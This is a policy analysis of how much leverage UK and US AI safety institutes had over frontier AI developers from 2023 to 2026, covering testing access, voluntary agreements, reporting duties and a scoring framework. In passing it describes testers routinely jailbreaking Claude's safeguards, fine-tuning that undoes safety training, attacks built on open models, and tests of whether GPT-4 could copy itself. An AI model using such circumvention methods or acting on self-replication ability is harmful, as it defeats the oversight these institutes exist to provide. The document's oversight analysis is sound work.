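# Did government AI safety institutes become less dependent on developer cooperation by 2026?

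## What did governments need from AI developers in 2023?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023. Both were to examine private companies' models, but neither could make a company hand one over. The developer, the company that trains and controls a model, decided whether government testers saw it before the public did, which version they saw and how long they had it.

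### Frontier models and who holds them

The institutes focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, though the term is loosely defined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, acknowledges that the term is contested and uses it to mean the "cutting edge" of the technology.

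A model consists largely of its weights. President Biden's executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it, including to stop it from refusing requests. Some developers publish their weights, and their models are called open-weight models. Many of the leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions and receive answers. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) attribute this to commercial concerns and worry about misuse. They add that it makes it hard for outsiders to get enough access to do important safety research.

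Developers also shape what a model will do for its users. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. OpenAI first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then fine-tunes it (trains it further, on less data) to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer and to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add classifiers, which are separate filters that flag or block harmful questions and answers. Refusal training and filters together make up a model's safeguards. They can stop a user from getting at a dangerous ability, but the model still has it.

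### Why the public product is not enough

GPT-4 is a good example because OpenAI published an unusual amount about who had tested what. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the months between, outsiders could examine it only if OpenAI let them, and it engaged more than 50 experts to do so. Some of them tested an early version that had few safeguards. OpenAI based much of its own account of GPT-4's dangers on that version because it posed more risk than the finished product in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods. A tester who waited for the public release would have met refusals in many of the same areas, and could not have been sure whether the model was unable to help or only declining to.

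Early access had limits. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But OpenAI had given the center only several early versions and had not let it fine-tune them. The final version could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. OpenAI wrote that the center would need to test the final version and be able to fine-tune it before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) later reported that, on a pilot set of tasks, the released GPT-4 completed a few that the early version had not. This evidence is thin, but it shows that pre-deployment testing (testing by outsiders before general release) can understate a model's abilities if the developer keeps improving the model after the testers have finished.

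*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies these differences by what testers may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get.

Testers who have only the public product are worst off. Safeguards hide the full extent of what the model can do, usage caps can prevent testers from running enough trials for a statistically sound result, and any danger they find has already reached the public. Early access lets them find dangers before release. A "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, lets them measure what the model is able to do. Deeper access lets them fine-tune the model on their own data or inspect its internal calculations, which can reveal behavior that questions and answers miss.

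Testers need information from developers because a test result means little without context. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful, but Charnock and colleagues note that full internal reports and transcripts would let an outsider check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Records of the training data would also help testers judge which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. Testers also need time. Those who get one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. They can run tests they already have, but they seldom have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

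Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit outside testers' access. Testers with deep access could leak trade secrets or the weak points of a model's filters, and company staff have to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards borrowed from other industries could address most of these problems, but developers may not adopt them. As late as January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still relied on public products and public information. When developers granted more access, it was usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and developers had substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessors could publish.

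### Two institutes without powers

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the British government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, the responsible department had one AI researcher, as he recalled in a progress report by the AI Security Institute (2024). That month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. It was unclear exactly what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

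On 26 October, a week before Britain's international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) announced in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the taskforce's work would lead to a permanent institute. He argued that only the developers were testing their models, that they should not be "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also argued that legislation would have to wait, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This argument was circular, because the government needed access to the models to understand them, and without a law it depended on the companies for that access. Sunak more or less acknowledged this when he said that the government's efforts "also depend on collaboration with the AI companies themselves".

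In the founding paper, which ministers presented to Parliament in November, the UK government gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government said the institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not run its evaluations as pass/fail tests. The institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", but the government said only that it would "seek" the access companies had already pledged to the taskforce. Any information sharing by companies would be voluntary.

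The American institute had a similar brief. On 1 November, the Commerce Department announced that it would set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for safety and testing, provide environments in which researchers could evaluate models, and draw on partners in industry and universities. Rappler reported that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the summit, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up." In an interview the following summer, published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described it as "not a regulatory organization" and based its plans for testing on commitments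 from the leading developers.

The US government had one compulsory power that the UK government lacked. The executive order Biden signed days before the summit used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to direct the commerce secretary to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Under the text in the Federal Register, companies would have to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their own red-team tests (structured attempts to make a model misbehave). But the power belonged to the commerce secretary, not the institute, and it covered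 reports and records, without requiring developers to give government testers access to their models.

### The Bletchley announcement

On 2 November, the second day of the summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met industry leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the outcome as a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release. Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access".

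The text the participants agreed is much softer. In the chair's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and acknowledged that these tests should take place both before and after deployment. Governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing capability, and would plan to share results with one another where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Governments also accepted an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", without specifying who would carry them out. No company committed to supplying a particular model in a particular form by a particular date, and the participants set no consequence for refusing.

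UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the testing agreement was voluntary or binding, while Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described it as non-binding. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk a day earlier but did not sign up to the testing plan, according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*.

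In the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they looked forward to working with the institute. Executives from Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and others sent similar messages, but none of them promised a specific kind of access. *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK government's release on the testing plan, quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling voluntary commitments good but not "meaningful without more accountability". Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, went further and promised a binding requirement to submit new models for independent tests, UKTN reported.

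Loose wording does not prove that the companies meant to withhold cooperation. But governments could count on little more than the awkwardness a chief executive would feel in turning away an institute a year after praising it in front of ten governments.

### What the institutes lacked

At the end of 2023, the two institutes had no right to see an unreleased model, with or without its safeguards. They also could not demand the records of how a developer had trained and tested it, though the American institute might benefit from the reports that developers had to send to the Commerce Department. Neither institute could penalize a developer that refused to cooperate.

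Governments also had no substitute for developers' cooperation. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce and promised its institute priority use of new public supercomputers. These would let the institute run open-weight models without a developer's permission, but not models whose weights were kept on a company's own servers. In exchange for cooperation, governments could offer secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that companies needed for serious tests of those dangers, though a company could still decide to do without it. The comparison that follows measures these gaps in access, information, sanctions and exit (how easily either side can do without the other).

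That comparison centers on three bodies. The US institute, still part of NIST, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects CAISI's technical expertise to give it a meaningful role in federal reviews of frontier models. The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, which did not yet exist at the time of the Bletchley summit, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Other authorities run compulsory measures alongside these bodies: US export controls, US state disclosure laws, and China's filing system for AI services.

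Dependence on developers was still a concern in 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, judged AISI to have world-class technical capacity but to still rely on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of a new US executive order from the same summer, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. But by then governments had also gained powers that nobody had offered them at Bletchley. If a developer refused to cooperate in December 2026, what could a state see, learn, punish or stop that it could not in 2023?

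## How can a state's leverage over an AI developer be measured?

Leverage is a state's ability to change a developer's behavior against the developer's wishes. A testing agreement is weak evidence of leverage because a company may share its model willingly or because it has no choice, and outsiders can tell which only when the company wants to refuse. The four measures (access, information, sanctions and exit) therefore cover what a state could get without the developer's goodwill. Each is scored from 0 to 3.

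| Step | Access | Information | Sanctions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The public product | What the company publishes | Bad publicity | The company can walk away at little cost, and the state has no substitute |
| 1 | The model before release, with its safeguards | What the company chooses to tell testers | Loss of government business or help | Leaving would cost the company something, but the state would lose more |
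| 2 | A version without safeguards | Reports that the law requires | Fines | Leaving would hurt both sides about equally |
| 3 | Weights and internal systems | Any relevant record, with penalties for false answers | A ban on release | The company cannot afford to leave, and the state could manage without it |

The steps are in order but not evenly spaced, and adding up the four scores would mislead. It would give the same total to a state that could ban a model without knowing anything about it and a state that knew everything about the model but had no power to act, even though a developer would have very different reasons to worry about each.

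### What each level of access lets a tester find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to distinguish levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can ask the model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the tester can also see the weights and the calculations behind its answers, and can retrain the model. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between.

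Black-box testers can find a failure but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible questions to try. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester could hold hundreds of conversations, posing as a conservative in some and a liberal in others, and see no difference in the answers, yet the model might still pander in the next one. A white-box tester could check whether the model's internal calculations contain information about the user's politics. If nobody can recover that information, there is much better reason to think the model won't pander in this way, although the methods for checking are still imperfect.

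White-box testers can also look for abilities that a developer has trained a model to hide. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. Testers can find some of these hidden abilities if they are given a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the tester still sees only the model's answers, but it has its own step in the table because testers can learn more from it than from ordinary black-box access.

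Testers can do most of this without a copy of the weights if the developer lets them run their analyses on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it permits every white-box technique they list except copying the model. It is nearly as good as having the weights for learning about a model, but it gives a state much less leverage because the developer can cut the connection. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. A state that could do that would hardly need the developer, which is one reason developers guard this kind of access so closely.

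Access to information is a separate measure of leverage because even full access to a model leaves some questions unanswered. Casper and colleagues call access to documents, source code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who has the weights but not the training data can't inspect that data for problems, such as the hateful and child-abuse material that researchers found in widely used public datasets after others had overlooked it. Access to the model is still necessary, because an auditor who has only paperwork can't test it.

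Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure by how much a company tells its testers, from brief assurances to full internal reports. The information column in the table is based instead on whether the company has to tell them, because a developer that volunteers everything this year could stop the next. Penalties for false answers are at the top because outsiders can rarely check what companies tell them. The UK government admitted in its 2023 founding paper for the institute that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results of tests that developers ran internally.

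### Penalties and the ability to walk away

Bad publicity is the weakest sanction because a company can put up with it. Losing government contracts or expert help hurts only a company that wants them. A fine is legally binding, but a rich developer may pay a small one and keep refusing to cooperate. Unlike these penalties, a ban on release takes away what the company hoped to gain by refusing.

Exit is harder to score because both sides have it. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organization by leaving it (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). Complaints tend to carry more weight when the person making them could leave. Governments at Bletchley had many opportunities to use voice but no option to exit.

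Political scientists have long studied companies' leverage over states. *It's Hard to Unplug from the Matrix* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2018) distinguishes three sources of business power. Companies can lobby and donate to campaigns. They can also threaten to leave or stop investing, which scholars call structural power. Some technology companies also have what the paper calls "platform power", which means that policymakers defer to them because so many consumers rely on them to reach goods, services and information. Good Authority's interview with Thelen, *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, describes a case that combined the threat to leave with an appeal to users. Uber threatened to pull out of California to persuade voters to pass Proposition 22, which would keep its drivers from gaining employee rights.

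That work is about companies like Uber and Google and may not fully apply to AI developers, since a developer that sells mainly to other businesses has fewer voters to mobilize. But a government that drives away a developer with many users still takes a product from its own citizens.

A state's ability to walk away from a developer depends on what it can do alone. Open-weight models help because a government can run them without permission and use them to develop attacks on closed models. Casper and colleagues report that researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, whose internal workings they could inspect, and then trying them on the closed one. A government tester would still need access to the closed model to try such attacks.

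### Powers, requests and favors

A developer may hand over a model because the law lets officials demand it, because officials have just used that power, because they asked informally and the developer feared something worse if it refused, or because it was happy to help. These four situations are easy to confuse because government testers can get access to the model in all of them, but they differ in what happens the next time officials ask.

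Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant who also worked on it, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee six days after the summit. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), illustrates all four.

Mian said that the Online Safety Act, then about two weeks old, gave the communications regulator Ofcom many of the legal powers it would need against harms created by AI. There was no record yet of how Ofcom would use them, but the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had already taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions over AI.

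Informal pressure can be very effective, but it is the hardest of the four to document. Mian also described a government unit that looked for disinformation on social media and spoke to the platforms when content broke their own rules. He did not suggest that the unit threatened anyone. But a platform that removes a post after such a conversation may be enforcing its rules or acting with the government's next bill in mind, and outsiders usually can't tell which. It is safest to count informal pressure as leverage only when there is evidence that the company expected a penalty.

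Under the testing agreement, companies gave access to their models voluntarily. Asked about that access, Clifford said it was "not a law" and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although the government believed they had entered into the agreement in good faith.

### The refusal test

A state's leverage over an AI developer can be measured by what the state could do if the developer finished a model and, before releasing it, refused to share it with the government. The test is whether the state could get the model anyway, or at least the records, and whether it could punish the refusal or stop the release. Leverage also depends on who would lose more if the company chose to leave rather than comply.

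In late 2023, the UK institute was at step 1 for both access to closed models and information when companies cooperated. Officials were still turning the June pledge by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic into what Clifford called "very complex documents" on commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The companies had already agreed not to use the institute's questions to develop future models. Officials were not asking for the weights. Clifford's principle was that testers need a model in whatever form the public will have it, so a government would test a chatbot as a chatbot and an open-weight model in full. Companies would also choose what information to give the institute.

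Clifford's principle is sensible as a minimum, and he said many of the companies would think it didn't go far enough. Its weakness is that some members of the public won't use a model only in the form they are given. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that users had broken one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours.

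If one of the developers refuses, access drops to 0 because the institute must wait for the public release and then use the product like any other customer. Information also drops to 0. Sanctions are at 0 because the government can't fine the company or delay the release. Exit is at 0 too, because no law made testing a condition of doing business in Britain, so a developer could stop working with the institute without leaving the country or losing its British customers.

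Even publicity, the bottom step on sanctions, works as a penalty only if somebody tells the public which developers refused the institute access. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern at suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access before release. It asked the next government to name any that had refused and to publish their reasons. According to Computer Weekly, the committee also wanted to know which models the institute had tested and whether any developer had declined to make a change the institute had requested.

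For comparison, in a simplified system of drug regulation, no one may legally sell a new medicine without a license. To get one, a company must submit its trial results, supply samples and open its factory to inspectors. Lying to the regulator is an offense. If the company withholds the trial results, the regulator refuses the license and the company can't sell the drug. The regulator doesn't have to search the company's offices or take it to court. Sanctions are at step 3, and because the company wants to sell, access and information are in practice at step 3 as well.

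An AI developer could ignore the UK institute and still release its model on schedule, so delay hurt the institute. In drug regulation, delay hurts the company, because the company cannot sell a drug without the regulator's approval. A government that wants leverage may therefore gain more from requiring approval before release than from giving its inspectors more powers.

The drug regulator isn't independent, though, because it still relies heavily on trials that the company designed and paid for. This makes the penalty for lying very important. The regulator's score on exit depends on the size of its market. A company will accept many demands to sell in a large country, but it may never apply in a small one, leaving patients there without the drug. A license also covers only sales. A ban on release would therefore restrain an AI developer less than it restrains a drug company, because an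 unreleased drug earns its maker little, while a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research and coding.

### Where the scores can mislead

The number of fines a regulator imposes doesn't reliably show how much leverage it has. It may impose none because every company complies for fear of being fined, or because its officials are too timid or too poorly staffed to use the power. The scores therefore start from what the law allows, and need to be weighed alongside evidence of whether officials have made demands and whether companies changed their plans as a result.

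Secrecy is a bigger problem, because it affects the evidence for every measure. The AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results. Developers sometimes withhold details too. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. The scores can reflect only the public record, so they miss any secret agreements or intelligence powers that would raise a state's score, and any private exceptions to published agreements that would lower it.

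The table also has no column for how long evaluators had to test a model. A month with an ordinary version might well be more useful than a few days with one that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

A high score doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Casper and colleagues consider deep access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, and they warn that a poor audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described its work as "a secondary check". It didn't have the capacity to test every model, and it didn't guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate. A government with no say over releases could reach the top step on access and find a serious danger, but it would still depend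 on the developer to act on it.

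## What did the US testing agreements give the government?

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced its first formal agreements for access to unreleased models, in separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with help from its British counterpart.

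### The 2024 memoranda

The memoranda let the government examine models, which went beyond the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies had already made to the Biden administration, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Until then, the US institute had relied partly on secondhand results. The UK institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared its findings with the US institute.

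The memoranda were not legally binding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, contrasted them with SB 1047, a California bill passed by state legislators the same week that would have penalized developers for violations. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the federal agreement, posting that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", which Jackson read as a dig at the bill. Perhaps a voluntary federal agreement appealed to companies partly as an alternative to a state law with penalties, but one social media post is weak evidence for that.

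The institute and the companies did not publish the memoranda. NIST's announcement doesn't specify which new models count as "major", how long before release the institute would get them, whether they would come with their safeguards, or how either side could end the arrangement. The memoranda may well cover all of this, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was keeping to them.

The public didn't have a full list of the companies involved. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, mentioned on a podcast that Elon Musk's company xAI also had a memorandum with the institute. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the two sides had signed it under Biden and never announced it. It was unclear whether xAI had given the institute any model to test, including Grok 3, which xAI had released the month before.

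### The first joint tests

The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They ran separate tests and helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. Both reports describe the access as lasting for a "limited period" but don't give the number of days. The institutes shared their initial findings with each developer before release. They published the Claude results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after.

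Many of the tests used the model as an agent, letting it work through a task in steps with software tools. For the American hacking test of o1, staff gave the model a virtual computer with standard security tools and 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. To pass a challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text in at least one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 messages. The British institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them privately developed, so a model was less likely to have seen those answers in training.

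The table compares each model with the best older model that the institutes tested alongside it. The Claude figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and most of the o1 figures from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
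| UK: "apprentice" hacking challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: average score for improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these differences are tiny. On the American hacking test, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best older model solved 14. The clearest advance was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges no other model had solved. NIST's summary gives o1's score on the British hacking test as 36%, well behind the best older model. The table instead uses the 46% given in the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which puts o1 level with that model.

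The American institute found that Claude scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions about biology research. When staff gave Claude specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute didn't publish its biology results for either model.

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, could routinely get around the safeguards. Anthropic still released the model, and NIST's summary mentions no change that the company made in response. This does not show that the release was reckless, since the institutes pointed out that other models had the same weakness and that developers can use other protections. But even if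 the institutes had thought the weakness serious enough to delay the release, they could only have asked Anthropic to wait.

In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warn readers not to treat the findings as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They tested a narrow set of dangers, spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and expected that users with more time would get better performance from the model. They hoped to run longer tests after release, as far as their agreements allowed.

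The o1 test shows how much the institutes depended on what the developer supplied. The early version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted their software to help it recover from errors and ran the tests, then made more adjustments and reran them when problems remained. This used up part of a short access period, and the institutes still thought that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. This may be why the institutes didn't test o1's safeguards, and it puts their access somewhere between access to an ordinary model and access to one without safeguards. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, mentions the institutes' tests but not their results.

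The government supplied a combination of specialists for these tests that few companies could easily hire. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the American hacking tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

### Compulsory reports and their end

The institute relied on agreements with developers, but another part of the Commerce Department could demand information. In January 2024, the administration began implementing the reporting requirement that Biden's executive order had created under the Defense Production Act (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That month, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey of AI developers, according to *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting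 Requirements*, by the law firm Baker Botts. The survey was mandatory for the companies the bureau selected, according to Covington, another law firm.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reports quarterly. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would report any model above the computing threshold in Biden's order and any very large computing cluster, including those they planned for the next six months, and the bureau would then send follow-up questions. Officials would have known about a large model before its developer offered it for testing, and perhaps before it was trained. NIST's announcement of the memoranda does not mention any such advance notice.

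The duty to report mattered most if a developer refused to cooperate. A company that turned the institute away still had to send the department the results of its own tests, which put the US government at step 2 on the scale for information. But the reports covered only the tests that companies had chosen to run. Boak noted that developers had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so a company with weak tests could have complied by reporting their results.

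The reporting duty lasted about a year. President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its testing and reporting requirements, in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). A new order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. On the scale for information, the revocation returned the federal government to relying on what developers chose to tell it. Trump could not repeal the Defense Production Act by executive order, so a president could use it to require reporting again as long as it remains law.

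The voluntary testing agreements outlasted the compulsory reporting duty because the companies and the new administration both still wanted them. In February 2025 Anthropic announced that both institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. The reporting duty rested on an executive order, which a new president could revoke alone. This is a point in favor of relying on consent, although an act of Congress requiring the reports would have been harder to undo.

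### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute was in danger in early 2025. Most of its employees were on probation, and so easy to dismiss, and they expected cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Musk. Axios attributed the institute's survival at that point to resistance in Congress, its staff's technical expertise and general support from the technology industry. So the institute needed the industry's goodwill both to stay open and to get access to companies' models. Musk's position was especially awkward because his cost-cutters threatened an office that had an agreement to test his company's models.

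On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI, and would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

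Almost nothing changed on the four measures, despite the new name and the hostility to regulation. CAISI would still test models for dangers to national security through "voluntary agreements" with developers. Lutnick gave it no power to demand a model or a document.

NIST later announced that it had renegotiated the existing agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The public had not seen the original texts, so it couldn't tell whether the new ones gave testers more or less than before.

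### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements fulfilled the administration's July 2025 pledge to work with companies on vetting their models for national security risks, and came after officials had become alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). CAISI now had public agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But xAI already had an unannounced memorandum, so the number of developers with agreements had grown less since the end of the Biden administration than the public announcements suggested.

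NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of the terms. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, although Lutnick's original instructions mentioned only unclassified evaluations.

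This was much better access than the institutes had described in 2024. With developers' cooperation, CAISI now often reached step 2 on access. In classified facilities, testers could compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. CAISI could also see models that the public might not get for months, if ever.

NIST didn't specify how many of the 40 evaluations happened before release, which models they covered, how long testers had or how often a developer changed something as a result. "Frequently" could mean most of the time or a large minority of cases. The agreements' support for classified testing doesn't show how much of it CAISI had done. NIST called the changes that might follow from its work "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could still receive a worrying result and do nothing.

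Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* is just as vague about obligations. It describes joint work with NIST on ways to probe models for unexpected behavior and misuse, including shared datasets and testing procedures, and announces a separate agreement with the UK institute. It doesn't commit Microsoft to supply a particular model by a particular date. Microsoft says it wants the government's help because tests for national security dangers depend on expertise "uniquely held" by institutions like CAISI and AISI. This is some evidence that a developer would now lose something by leaving, though a company's announcement of a partnership is bound to be flattering.

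The announcement disappeared within a week. On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's website. People familiar with the matter told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning, Gold reported in August in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Trump signed the order in June, and it kept testing voluntary. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was told to pause its public reports while officials put the order into effect.

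Deleting a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, and these accounts don't suggest that the companies withdrew. But the episode shows that CAISI depended on the White House as well as on developers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

*What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In late November, its web page listed nearly the same functions as Lutnick's statement, including "voluntary agreements" with developers.

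### Wider coverage and dependence

The scores below cover only the testing agreements and the reporting duty, and exclude other powers such as export controls. Where a cell has two scores, the second is the score if a developer refused to cooperate.

| Period | Access | Information | Sanctions for refusing a test | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024: memoranda and compulsory reports | Between 1 and 2, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 0 | 0 |
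| From January 2025: memoranda alone | Between 1 and 2, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From May 2026: agreements with five developers | Often 2, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 0 | 1 |

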